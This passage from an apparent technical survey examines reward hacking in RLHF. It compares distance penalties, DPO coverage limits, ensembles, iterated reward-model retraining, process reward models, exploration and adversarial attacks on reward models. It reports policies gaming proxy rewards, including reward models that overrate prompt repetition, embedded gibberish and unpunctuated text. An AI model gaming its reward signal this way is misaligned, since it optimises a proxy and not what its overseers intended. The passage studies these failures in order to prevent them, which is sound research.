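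Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every environment. The χ² penalty on visited states and actions beat the usual KL penalty most clearly for insulin, where penalising action choices gave no improvement over the base policy. For the language model, the difference between the penalties was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Results for other versions of the method were mixed. In traffic, a χ² penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions, and in the pandemic environment a KL penalty on states did best, at −10.24.

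All of these figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Designers who can't measure true reward can't choose the strength that way, and they don't know r exactly either.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain in this worst case, also in standard deviations, is

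r · g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − g² )

For the three routes, this raises the guaranteed gain of always taking the honest route from 0.16 to 0.20, while the actual gain is 0.26. For the loophole, it gives a loss of 0.54, which equals the actual loss.

Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on true reward. The worst-case comparison favours their method, which optimises worst-case reward. Their findings about the discriminator are more useful. In some environments, policies trained with the earlier method still visited states that the base policy never visited, because the discriminator had too little training to recognise them. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits. Liu and colleagues detected no such visits in the pandemic and insulin environments, but they could not rule out that the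 discriminator had missed them.

### Why training on fixed pairs needs wider coverage

A restriction works only if training checks which states the policy reaches. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not check this. It trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes in likelihood against the starting policy, which resembles a KL penalty, but it does so only for responses in the dataset.

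Suppose the starting policy gives only responses A and B, and DPO has learned the right ratio between their probabilities. Multiplying both probabilities by 0.6 leaves that ratio, and so the training loss, unchanged. The remaining 40% of the probability can go to a response C that nobody has judged. Song and colleagues used an example like this to prove that DPO cannot guarantee any level of performance unless the data cover every response that a policy could give.

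Standard RLHF samples from the current policy during training and calculates the KL penalty on those samples. If the policy starts giving response C, which had a starting probability of zero, the penalty becomes infinite. If reward-model scores lie between −R and R and the penalty has weight β, the trained policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is at most 2R/β. The data therefore need to cover only the policies within that distance. For both DPO and RLHF, the possible loss is proportional to √ε times the largest concentrability coefficient, where ε is the mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. The largest coefficient is taken over all policies for DPO, but only over the nearby ones for RLHF.

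DPO and similar methods overoptimise in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 are used in place of true reward.

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to DPO and calculates it on fresh samples from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. It still did worse than standard reinforcement learning with a reward model. The fresh samples need no labels because HyPO uses them only to measure how far the policy has moved, so they can't show whether the new responses are good.

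### Lowering scores that are uncertain

A distance penalty applies to all unfamiliar behaviour, whether or not the proxy is likely to be wrong about it. Pessimism instead lowers each score according to its uncertainty and optimises the lowered score. With 45 outcome labels on the honest route, subtracting two standard errors reduces that route's score from 0.8 to about 0.65. The unlabelled loophole gets the lowest possible reward, 0, so the policy takes the honest route.

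If the lowered scores never exceed the true ones, only the proxy's error on the best policy can cause a loss, so the data need to cover only that policy, not everything training might produce. But according to Song and colleagues, the known algorithm with this guarantee is computationally intractable and would be hard to scale to language models. They suspect that a KL penalty is too weak to replace it.

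Reward-model ensembles are a more practical approximation. Designers train several reward models, for example from different random starting points, and use the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. This detects behaviour that the models score differently because the labels don't determine its reward. If five models give the loophole 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, it receives the lowest score, 0.2, and the honest route scores higher.

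Disagreement between the models doesn't expose errors they share. If all five have learned from the same labels to reward results that look finished, they will all give the loophole about 1.0. In Liu and colleagues' language-model experiment, an ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the starting policy.

### The cost of staying close

A penalty on distance discourages good new behaviour as well as bad. Suppose the three-route task had a fourth route with a true reward and a proxy reward of 1.0, and the base policy took it 1% of the time. At the same λ, a policy that always took this route would get a penalised score of 0.03, the same as the loophole policy. If the base policy never took the route, χ² would be infinite and the bound could not guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also constructed cases in which a policy improves both rewards without leaving familiar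 states, yet their bound does not guarantee an improvement for any policy.

The pandemic results may reflect this drawback. The χ² penalty on states and actions closed only 11% of the gap between the base policy and the one trained on true reward for the pandemic task, compared with 84% for traffic and 86% for insulin. The proxy's omission of political costs could also explain much of the shortfall.

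Unlabelled behaviour can be better than anything in the data. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best response is missing from the preference pairs, but DPO can still make it more likely because the reward depends on features that this response shares with the labelled ones. A tight penalty would limit this improvement too, so restricting the policy gives up the least improvement when the starting policy is already close to the best one.

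Staying close to the starting policy also doesn't guarantee safety. Gao and colleagues note that a well-targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain harmful reply once in a billion answers and the trained policy gives it once in a hundred, with all other replies in the same relative proportions. The KL divergence between them is about 0.15 nats. Picking the better of two samples from the starting policy produces a larger divergence, 0.19 nats.

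The χ² divergence is far more sensitive to this change, with a value of about 100,000. But if the harmful reply goes from once in a billion answers to once in a million, a thousandfold increase, χ² is only about 0.001. If a discriminator compares a few thousand samples from each policy, the reply will probably not be among them, but a system that gives a billion answers will produce it about a thousand times.

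## Retraining the reward model on the policy's new behaviour

A penalty on distance keeps a policy near behaviour that people have judged, at the price of whatever lies further away. Designers who can afford more feedback can let the policy move and collect new judgements wherever it goes. The usual loop has four steps:

1. Sample episodes from the current policy.
2. Get feedback on them, usually by asking which of two is better.
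3. Retrain the reward model with the new labels.
4. Optimise the policy against the new reward model, and return to step 1.

In the three-route example, the policy trained on the first reward model takes the unlabelled loophole, which that model scores at 1.0. The next 45 outcome labels are therefore all for the loophole, and they average 0 ± 0.07. After retraining on all its labels, the reward model ranks the honest route first. In the original example, it was hard to get anyone to take the loophole and have it judged, but here the policy takes it because the reward model overrates it.

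The correction may need many rounds. If there were ten unlabelled loopholes that all scored 1.0, and each policy always took a single route, the first ten policies would each take a different loophole and only the eleventh would take the honest route. The labelled answers also have to include the exploit. If designers label 1,000 pairs of answers per round and the policy uses an exploit once in 1,000 answers, they have a 14% chance of missing it. If the policy uses the exploit once in 100,000 answers, the chance is 98%. The loop therefore tends to correct an exploit only after training has made it common.

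### Labels that stop early

The modern form of this loop goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari players without access to the tasks' true reward. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent trained on predicted reward, people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours of work, which would have cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

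The researchers halved the labelling rate each time the training time doubled, so they collected roughly the same number of labels during each doubling. This was a compromise between having a good reward model at the start and keeping it up to date as the agent reached new states.

To test whether the timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues also ran a version that gathered all its comparisons at the beginning. It used about as many simulated labels as the full method (700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game), so the two versions differed mainly in which behaviour the labels described. The version with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same rally went on forever. The researchers' explanation is that the agent's behaviour changes during training, so early labels capture only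 part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses almost every point, so clips of its play can teach a reward model much more about losing than about winning.

This failure is fairly mild, since an endless rally is still better than losing. The reward model underrated scoring, and labels on a policy's own behaviour don't reliably correct that kind of error. Continued labelling probably helped in Pong because an improving player sometimes wins a point by luck, and the comparisons then favour the clip showing that point.

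In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues reported a problem with reward models overrating agents' behaviour. They trained agents on nine games, starting from recordings of an expert player. A program that read the game's score made most of the comparisons, so the true reward was known. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 before training and the rest spread through it.

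They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its task should have been easier. It had a finished reward model from its first step, whereas the original agent had spent most of its training with a less complete version. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. As training went on, its predicted reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed.

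The frozen model had at least as many labels as any version the first agent trained on, but it lacked labels on the second agent's behaviour. Its training data came from the first agent's route through the game, and a new agent could leave that route and find loopholes that the first had never shown to the annotator. Coverage is relative to a particular policy's behaviour, so a reward model that worked well in one training run may be unsafe in the next.

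Exploitation also occurred in runs with continued labelling. Ibarz and colleagues saw the true score drop temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but they found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. They argue that an annotator can mark down an exploit as soon as it makes up a significant part of the agent's play. That was easy in most of their runs because the annotator was a program that could see the score.

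### New labels or more labels

Repeating the loop usually gives a designer newer labels and more of them, and either change could explain an improvement. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran several versions of the loop that help separate the two effects.

Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their main reward models had 70 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions for simulating human feedback, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on the results, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds for every version except one, which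 had four seeds.

In round one, true reward rose, then fell, and became negative once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200 nats. At that distance, a typical answer from the trained policy is about e²⁰⁰, or 10⁸⁷, times as likely under that policy as under the starting policy. No realistic number of labelled answers from the starting policy would include one like it, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

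Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data for later rounds. In the versions below, they reset the policy to its starting point at the beginning of every round.

| Reward model | Comparisons used | Whose answers they judge | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 1,000 | Starting policy | Negative beyond about 200 nats |
| Round four, newest data only | 1,000 | Policy from round three | Stays positive |
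| Round four, sample of all data | 1,000 | Policies from all rounds | Stays positive, slightly higher |
| Round four, all data | 4,000 | Policies from all rounds | Highest, especially from 50 to 200 nats |

The version that used only the newest data ("take last") is the most informative about coverage. In round four, its reward model trained on no more comparisons than in round one, covering the same number of instructions, and still with one judgement per pair of complete answers. The policy also had the same starting point and number of training steps. Only the answers that the gold model judged were different, and the collapse disappeared. Feedback density never changed, so it cannot explain the improvement. This version had four seeds, but the sampled version, which had eight, supports the same conclusion.

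The number of labels also mattered. The sampled data and the full data both mixed answers from all four rounds, but the full data had four times as many comparisons and led to clearly higher true reward.

The experiment doesn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers. Training one would show how much of the gain from the full data a designer could get by labelling more comparisons at the outset, without running the loop. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 may be valuable wherever the answers come from.

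Using only the newest data also carries a risk that the average results do not show. Suppose there are two loopholes, A and B, and the reward model gives 1.0 to any loophole it has no labels for. The first policy takes A. A reward model trained only on the new labels gives A 0 but still gives B 1.0, so the next policy takes B. That round's labels are all on B, so the next reward model has no data on A, and the third policy returns to A. The policy can alternate forever, even though people have judged both loopholes. If the designers keep all the labels, the third policy takes the honest route. Real policies are less extreme because they produce a mixture of answers and reward models generalise between them, but the example shows why old labels remain useful after the policy's behaviour has changed.

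Keeping all the data makes each round of reward-model training longer. To shorten training, Wolf and colleagues instead kept the old reward models and combined them by averaging their scores, averaging their parameters or taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging gave no significant gain over using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from pooled data by round four. Unlike the ensembles that Liu and colleagues found of little use, these have members trained on different policies' answers, so if an exploit appeared in any round, at least one member was probably trained on judgments of it.

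### What remains after four rounds

Improvements became small after three rounds for most versions, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after four. Because average scores can hide part of this overoptimisation, Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the reward model's and gold model's scores, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the two distributions grew more alike early on and then drifted apart again as the policy moved further away. This happened most quickly in the first round.

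There is a theoretical reason not to expect repeated retraining to converge. A reward model is stable if designers can optimise a policy against it, collect labels on the resulting behaviour, retrain, and get the same reward model back. A theorem about predictions that change what they predict guarantees that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. For example, if two routes score 0.80 and 0.79, lowering the first score by 0.02 can switch the policy entirely from the first route to the second.

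A reward model can stay the same under retraining and still be poor. In Chen and colleagues' two-step task, retraining would produce the same rival reward function each time, even though that function underrates a better option.

### Policies that do not recover

A corrected reward model doesn't automatically correct a policy that has already learned an exploit. Wolf and colleagues compared policies that were reset to the starting point in each round with policies that continued from the previous round, using the sampled data for both. The reset policies improved with every round. The others overoptimised again in round two and never recovered, with an average true reward at or below zero in rounds three and four.

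The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety. Reinforcement learning works by comparing answers that the policy has produced, so it has nothing to compare if the policy always gives the same answer. If the policy gives its exploit 99.99% of the time, a batch of 256 answers, the size used in these experiments, has about a 2.5% chance of containing anything else. The reward model may score the exploit at zero and the honest answer at one, but the policy rarely produces the honest answer during training. New labels are also less informative, because the two answers in each pair are likely to be almost the same.

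Starting each round from a policy partway between the previous round's initial and final policies was a compromise. Average performance improved steadily, and more so with the larger reward models, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. Returning to the original policy was the most reliable choice, but it means each round has to relearn whatever the last one got right, which limits how far the policy can improve.

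Timing therefore matters as well as coverage. Feedback can redirect the policy while an exploit is still one of several behaviours, but after the policy has collapsed onto the exploit, the same feedback may only improve the reward model. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on clips from an untrained agent before reinforcement learning began, to reduce the chance that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model.

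### When every step already has a score

In the experiments so far, people or programs compared clips or whole answers. If dense scores prevented exploitation, retraining the reward model would be less necessary when a policy is trained on a process reward model. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) provides a test. The agents play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. An agent types up to 30 commands, one at a time, and the game reports whether it succeeded.

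Choudhury's method, AgentPRM, lets the current policy play many games and records every situation and action. The target score for an action estimates its Q-value by averaging the results of all the games in which the policy took that action in the same situation. A PRM learns to predict these targets, and the policy then trains on the PRM's score for every action. The reward is therefore dense, although the underlying feedback is still one result per game.

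With a PRM trained on 10,000 games, the policy's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70% as training continued past step 400, while the PRM's score kept rising. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping that disagreement between them would warn of exploitation, but all their scores rose together. The exploitation occurred even though the policy received a score for every step and was trained with a KL penalty.

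Repeatedly retraining the process reward model (PRM) worked better. After each round, Choudhury collected new games from the improved policy, trained a new PRM on them and continued training the policy. Success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% at the start to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. In each round, success levelled off as the policy began to exploit the PRM outside its training data, and retraining the PRM allowed success to rise again.

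Each round continued training the previous round's policy, an approach that had failed for Wolf and colleagues. It probably worked here partly because Choudhury ended each round when success levelled off rather than waiting for a collapse. The KL penalty may also have helped. It measured distance from the policy that each round started with, whose games had supplied the PRM's training data, so the region where the policy could safely move shifted along with the labels. Wolf and colleagues measured distance in the same way, but their penalty was very weak.

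Some of the improvement over the rounds probably came from ordinary learning that had little to do with exploits. In another experiment, Choudhury kept the first PRM and the same starting policy but began half of the training from situations an expert had reached. This change alone raised the first round's best result from 73.9% to 82%. The second PRM also had more successful games to learn from than the first, which may explain why the largest gain came in round two.

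Choudhury's paper does not show whether more games from the old policy would have worked as well as games from the updated one. Choudhury names too few games as a possible cause of the exploitation and announces a comparison of PRMs trained on 10,000 and 70,000 games, but plots the rising score and falling success only for 10,000. The curves for 70,000 compare two ways of training the PRM, which performed about equally well. The main results do not answer the question either, because the paper gives the number of games per round as 10,000 in one place and 70,000 in another.

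The closest substitute is an experiment on stability, in which a policy trained with a PRM based on 10,000 games fell from 64% success to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then mixed the PRM's targets equally with advantages estimated from 70,000 games played by a separate reference policy, which won 65% of the time. Training became steady, and the trained policy reached 82% success. The larger dataset probably helped by reducing noise, but it came from another policy and was used to estimate a different quantity. The experiment therefore doesn't show what 60,000 extra games from the original policy would have done.

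A variant called InversePRM uses 10,000 demonstrations by an expert agent instead of results from the game. It trains the PRM to distinguish the expert's moves from those of every policy so far. This treats new behaviour as bad until it resembles the expert's, so an exploit loses its high score once the policy's games enter the training data. Success rose from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% for a model that only imitated the demonstrations. The drawback is that the method also treats good moves as bad if the expert never makes them.

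For mathematics and programming, people would have to label the steps of each new batch of solutions, which is expensive. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) argues that this expense makes PRMs vulnerable to reward hacking, and proposes a method called PRIME that avoids it. PRIME keeps updating the PRM during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest answers and a single label for each answer. The PRM is itself a language model. It scores each token by the log ratio of the token's probability under the PRM to its probability under a reference model, and training adjusts the PRM until the sum of these scores over the whole answer matches the label. The token scores then serve as step rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the policy's credit combines these step rewards with the outcome reward.

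This is a practical counterpart to Jia and colleagues' result that outcome labels can be enough to recover useful step rewards. It also shows that sparse feedback can have broad coverage. The feedback is as sparse as it can be, with one judgement per answer, but it covers whatever the policy produces, and the dense scores are derived from it. If a policy started replying "Happy Birthday", as Cheng and colleagues' did, the next batch of labels would mark those replies wrong and the PRM would learn to score them lower.

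PRIME improved average performance on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over a version trained only to imitate good answers, with both starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That comparison covers the whole method, including the outcome rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of updating the PRM. A fair test would compare two runs that differ only in whether the PRM stays frozen.

### Why a frozen reward model can still help

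Swamy and colleagues raise a difficulty for the view that online training succeeds because of coverage. They proved that, under ideal conditions, training online against a reward model and training directly on the same preferences have exactly the same best policies. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and, most importantly, that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences.

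A policy can serve as a reward model, with the logarithm of the probability it gives an answer as that answer's score. Suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 75% of the time. In the standard model of comparisons, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two scores, so the reward model scores A higher by log 3, about 1.1. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for variety then makes an answer's probability proportional to e raised to its score, so A becomes three times as likely as B. Direct training on the comparisons fits the same ratio in one step.

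The theorem holds whatever the coverage of the data, but coverage still matters. The comparisons don't limit the score of an answer that nobody judged, or its probability in direct training. Both methods therefore have the same wide range of equally good solutions, including some in which the unjudged answer is the most common one. Under these conditions, online sampling can't fill a gap in the data, because nobody judges the samples.

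In practice, online training did better even with a frozen reward model. On the summarisation task, a policy with 1.4 billion parameters won 49.7% of comparisons with human-written summaries after direct training and 52.2% after a second pass through the same data. Replacing the second pass with online training raised the win rate to 59.3%. Swamy and colleagues accept that part of the reason is better control of the distance from the starting policy, which Song and colleagues linked to coverage. But online training still did better when Swamy and colleagues used the same regulariser in both kinds of training.

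Their preferred explanation, that judging is easier to learn than doing, is clearest in their example of a maze. A reward model needs to learn only that a good path reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a policy must learn the right direction in every cell. The reward model can therefore learn its simpler rule from few examples, and reinforcement learning then derives the policy from it.

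If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should vanish when judging an output is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When summaries could be only two words long, online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to just 23.2%. When the score measured word overlap with a hidden reference summary, so that a good judge would have to know the reference and could copy it, online training changed the overlap from 0.354 to 0.352. The second test is more convincing because coverage could also explain the first result. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a dataset of the same size covers them better, which should also shrink the gap.

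The objection removes one common argument for coverage. If online training beats direct training while the reward model stays frozen, the advantage may arise because judging outputs is easier than producing them, so it is poor evidence that the policy needed feedback on new states. But the objection doesn't apply to the retraining loop, where the labels on new behaviour come from a game's score, a gold model or a check of the final answer. Swamy and colleagues themselves contrast a frozen model's labels with "truly new information" from a ground-truth reward.

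The ease of judging compared with acting also cannot explain why retraining reduced exploitation. Wolf and colleagues used a reward model and reinforcement learning in every round, so round one had any advantage that comes from judging, but it still collapsed. The same is true of the frozen reward models in Atari. In ALFWorld, training against a PRM helped at first and then reduced success from 82% to 70%. The ease of judging could explain the early gains, but the later loss came from the PRM's scores on behaviour that was absent from its training games.

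## Exploration and the choice of which states to label

In the retraining loop, the policy's current behaviour determines which states get feedback. This works for an exploit that the policy already uses, but labels rarely reach one that it hardly ever meets. Suppose a loophole appears in a fraction p of episodes. The chance that n labelled episodes all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so seeing it at least once with 95% probability takes

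n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

episodes, which is about 3/p when p is small.

| How often the policy takes the loophole | Labelled episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 |

Step labels on episodes that don't contain the loophole help only if the reward model can infer the loophole's value from steps that also occur in those episodes. Suppose episodes have 20 steps, the loophole appears in 1 of 1,000 episodes, and designers can collect 2,000 judgements. If they label every step of 100 episodes, there is a 90% chance that none contains the loophole. If they instead give 2,000 episodes one judgement each, that chance falls to 14%.

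Labelling on-policy episodes during training takes far fewer episodes because training makes the loophole more common, but this also means that designers find it only after the policy has begun to learn it. Suppose the reward model overrates the loophole, so that each update doubles the policy's odds of taking it, and designers label 50 new episodes before each update. They have about a 96% chance of seeing the loophole within the first six batches, or 300 episodes. By the sixth batch, though, the policy takes it 3% of the time, 31 times as often as at the start. If designers wait for ten updates before labelling anything, five episodes are enough, but the policy already takes the loophole half the time.

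Exploration means deliberately trying behaviour that the policy would otherwise seldom choose. If it raises the loophole's frequency from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, designers need only 149 labelled episodes to find it, but training also gets twenty times as many chances to reinforce it. Exploration therefore reduces exploitation only if people judge the behaviour it uncovers. If the reward model is frozen, nothing corrects the loophole's score, so a policy that explores more is likely to learn the exploit sooner.

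### Asking where models disagree

Designers can choose to label the behaviour that would teach the reward model most, instead of labelling whatever the policy does. A common rule, used by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, is to train several reward models and ask people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagree. If a fraction q of the models prefers the first clip, the disagreement is q(1 − q). A three-to-two split among five models gives 0.24, and a unanimous prediction gives 0.

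Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, applied this rule to fixed recordings from simulated tasks. A program that knew the true reward answered the queries. They first replaced every reward in the recordings with zero or a constant. On many standard tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the original rewards, so success on those tasks is little evidence that a reward model is good.

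They selected five tasks because the replacement did hurt there, and disagreement queries beat randomly chosen ones on four of them. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. In the larger of two mazes, disagreement queries led to a score of 86 and random ones to 72, but in a traffic-merging task, random queries led to 110 and disagreement queries to 89. Each score is an average of only three runs. The study measured how well policies performed for a given number of queries, not exploitation.

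This rule misses errors that all the models share, as do the ensembles used to lower uncertain scores. If every model ranks a loophole above the intended route, designers never request labels for the loophole.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, raise a different objection. Reward models can disagree about behaviour that has no bearing on the best policy, and labels there do little to improve it. Their method also chooses among fixed recordings, but it trains a value function from each reward model, to predict the total reward still to come. It then picks the two recordings τ₁ and τ₂ that maximise

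| [V_i(τ₁) − V_j(τ₁)] − [V_i(τ₂) − V_j(τ₂)] |

where V_i and V_j are two of the value functions. If V_i is 5 higher than V_j on both recordings, the expression is 0, because the two functions agree on which recording is better and by how much. If V_i gives them 10 and 4 while V_j gives them 5 and 9, the expression is 10, and a single comparison is strong evidence against one of the functions.

With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 57.0 for the best other method. In a comparison on seven tasks that varied only the choice of queries, the average score was 58 with random queries, 57 with disagreement queries and 83 with OPRIDE's. About two-thirds of the gain over random queries came from two of the seven tasks.

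These results also concern sample efficiency. Yang and colleagues try to limit overoptimisation by giving future rewards less weight where the value estimates vary most, but they judge this step by final performance too. Their bound on the policy's shortfall has one term that falls as the number of queries grows and another that doesn't, because it depends on how well the recordings cover the relevant behaviour. If none of the fixed recordings contains a loophole, no method of choosing among them can produce a query about it.

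### Pushing the policy towards new responses

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that sampling from the current policy may not produce anything beyond the existing data, even with fresh labels in every round. Their example has one decision with two actions, and the starting policy almost never takes the better one. The learner uses an online form of DPO. In each round, it samples two actions from the current policy, gets a label for which is better, and retrains on all the labels so far.

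If the KL penalty has weight β, then with some fixed probability, every policy in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best one by at least 1/8. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. A weak penalty allows the policy to move far from its starting point, but nothing makes it try the neglected action, so on-policy labels tend to leave that action underrated.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, adds one term to the loss that DPO minimises:

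α · Σ log π(τ̃)

The sum runs over responses τ̃ drawn from the starting policy, and α sets the term's strength. The loss falls as these responses become less likely, so training shifts probability to other responses unless the labels count against them. In each round, a judge compares one response from the current policy with one from the starting policy. The number of comparisons XPO needs grows with coverability, as in the bounds for online learning, so it can succeed even if the starting policy rarely produces good responses.

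Xie and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, using a separate preference model as the judge. XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on another, Arena-Hard, versus 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the extra term. Changing the random seed can move such win rates by three or four points, so both gains may be noise. Another model, trained on four times as many responses, scored 31.7 and 23.1.

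The experiment tested only sample efficiency. It could not have shown that exploration protects against exploitation of the judge, because the judge was a fixed model that also supplied the new labels. If exploration had led to a response that the judge overrated, the new labels would have repeated the mistake.

### Labelling behaviour before it happens

XPO's policy has to produce a bad response before anyone can label it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST that asks people about imagined episodes instead. It starts by training a model of the environment, for example on recordings of random actions. An optimiser then constructs an episode τ that maximises

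J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the episode's probability under the environment model, and a larger λ makes the episode more realistic. The method uses four versions of J in turn:

- disagreement between several reward models
- high predicted reward, which brings up behaviour that the reward model may overrate
- low predicted reward, which brings up behaviour that it considers unsafe
- distance from the episodes that already have labels

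A user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model retrains on these labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied, and an agent acts on the learned reward only after that. The high-reward queries are the most relevant to exploitation because they approximate what a policy would do if it maximised the current reward model.

The clearest test used a square area with a goal and a trap. In the training environment, the agent started in the lower left corner, and the trap was near the upper right. At test time, the agent started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap. A program that knew the true reward simulated the user. Two comparison methods collected labels on real episodes in the training environment, one by following a policy that maximised the current reward model and the other by acting at random. All three methods received one label per step,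 so their feedback was equally dense but covered different states.

ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The other two reward models recognised none, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues also measured vulnerability to exploitation, as the share of neutral or unsafe states that the reward model classified as good. With ReQueST, these errors became rare. In the initial demonstrations, the good states lay up and to the right of the neutral ones, so the reward model extrapolated that states beyond the goal were also good. The first high-reward queries fell in that region, and the user marked them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

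Dropping the high-reward queries made no difference in this task as long as the other three kinds remained, but dropping the disagreement queries hurt performance. ReQueST had no advantage when the agent started from the same place in training and testing, and could do worse than labelling real episodes.

The square was also easy to simulate accurately, because the researchers wrote its movement rules by hand. They let the queries place the agent anywhere. In a car-racing game, where ReQueST had to learn a model of the images, unrealistic queries were hard to interpret. ReQueST worked best there when its queries were restricted to sequences that the learned model could produce, but this restriction also limits the loopholes the queries can reveal.

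### Training a policy to attack the reward model

A chatbot that answers a single prompt doesn't need an environment model, because any text is an answer that someone can judge. Designers can therefore search directly for answers that the reward model overrates. These are hard to tell from good answers, because the reward model gives both high scores.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to tell them apart. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy whose reward is

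R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second one, and λ is about 10. The attacker gets this reward only if R₁ is above the average for the starting policy's answers to the same prompt, and a large penalty otherwise. On a scale where the average score is 0, an answer with R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −2 earns 21. If both models overrate an answer and give it 1, the attacker earns −9. The search therefore moves away from errors that the two models share.

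Adv-RM keeps the attacks with an unusually large gap between the scores and pairs each one with an above-average answer from the starting policy. It labels the attack as the worse answer without asking a person. It then adds about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trains a new reward model on the combined set, and repeats the process once.

These labels are reliable only if a large gap indicates a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues checked this with a gold reward model. The gap was almost uncorrelated with quality among the starting policy's ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacks. In that setting, more than 90% of the attacks got an above-average score from the target and a very low one from the gold model.

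The attacks also worked on three leading reward models. Human judges agreed that the attack was the worse answer in 100% of sampled pairs for a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The 27-billion-parameter model overrated answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model accepted gibberish in the middle of long texts, and the 340-billion-parameter model gave high scores to text without punctuation. Policies trained for three times as long as was useful produced successful attacks only 18 to 24% of the time.

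Bukharin and colleagues then measured exploitation by training policies against the repaired reward models. In the simulated setting, gold reward peaked only slightly higher than with ordinary reward models, but it fell much less as training continued. In a second experiment, with real preference data and other models as judges, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark barely changed, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so someone checking only accuracy would have seen little sign of the improvement.

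The two rounds used 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks resembled one another. Adv-RM collects no new feedback, since it labels attacks using existing models' scores and a fixed rule. People could judge the attacks instead and correct any wrong labels, but they would still see only the attacks on which the two models disagree.

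### What a full archive leaves open

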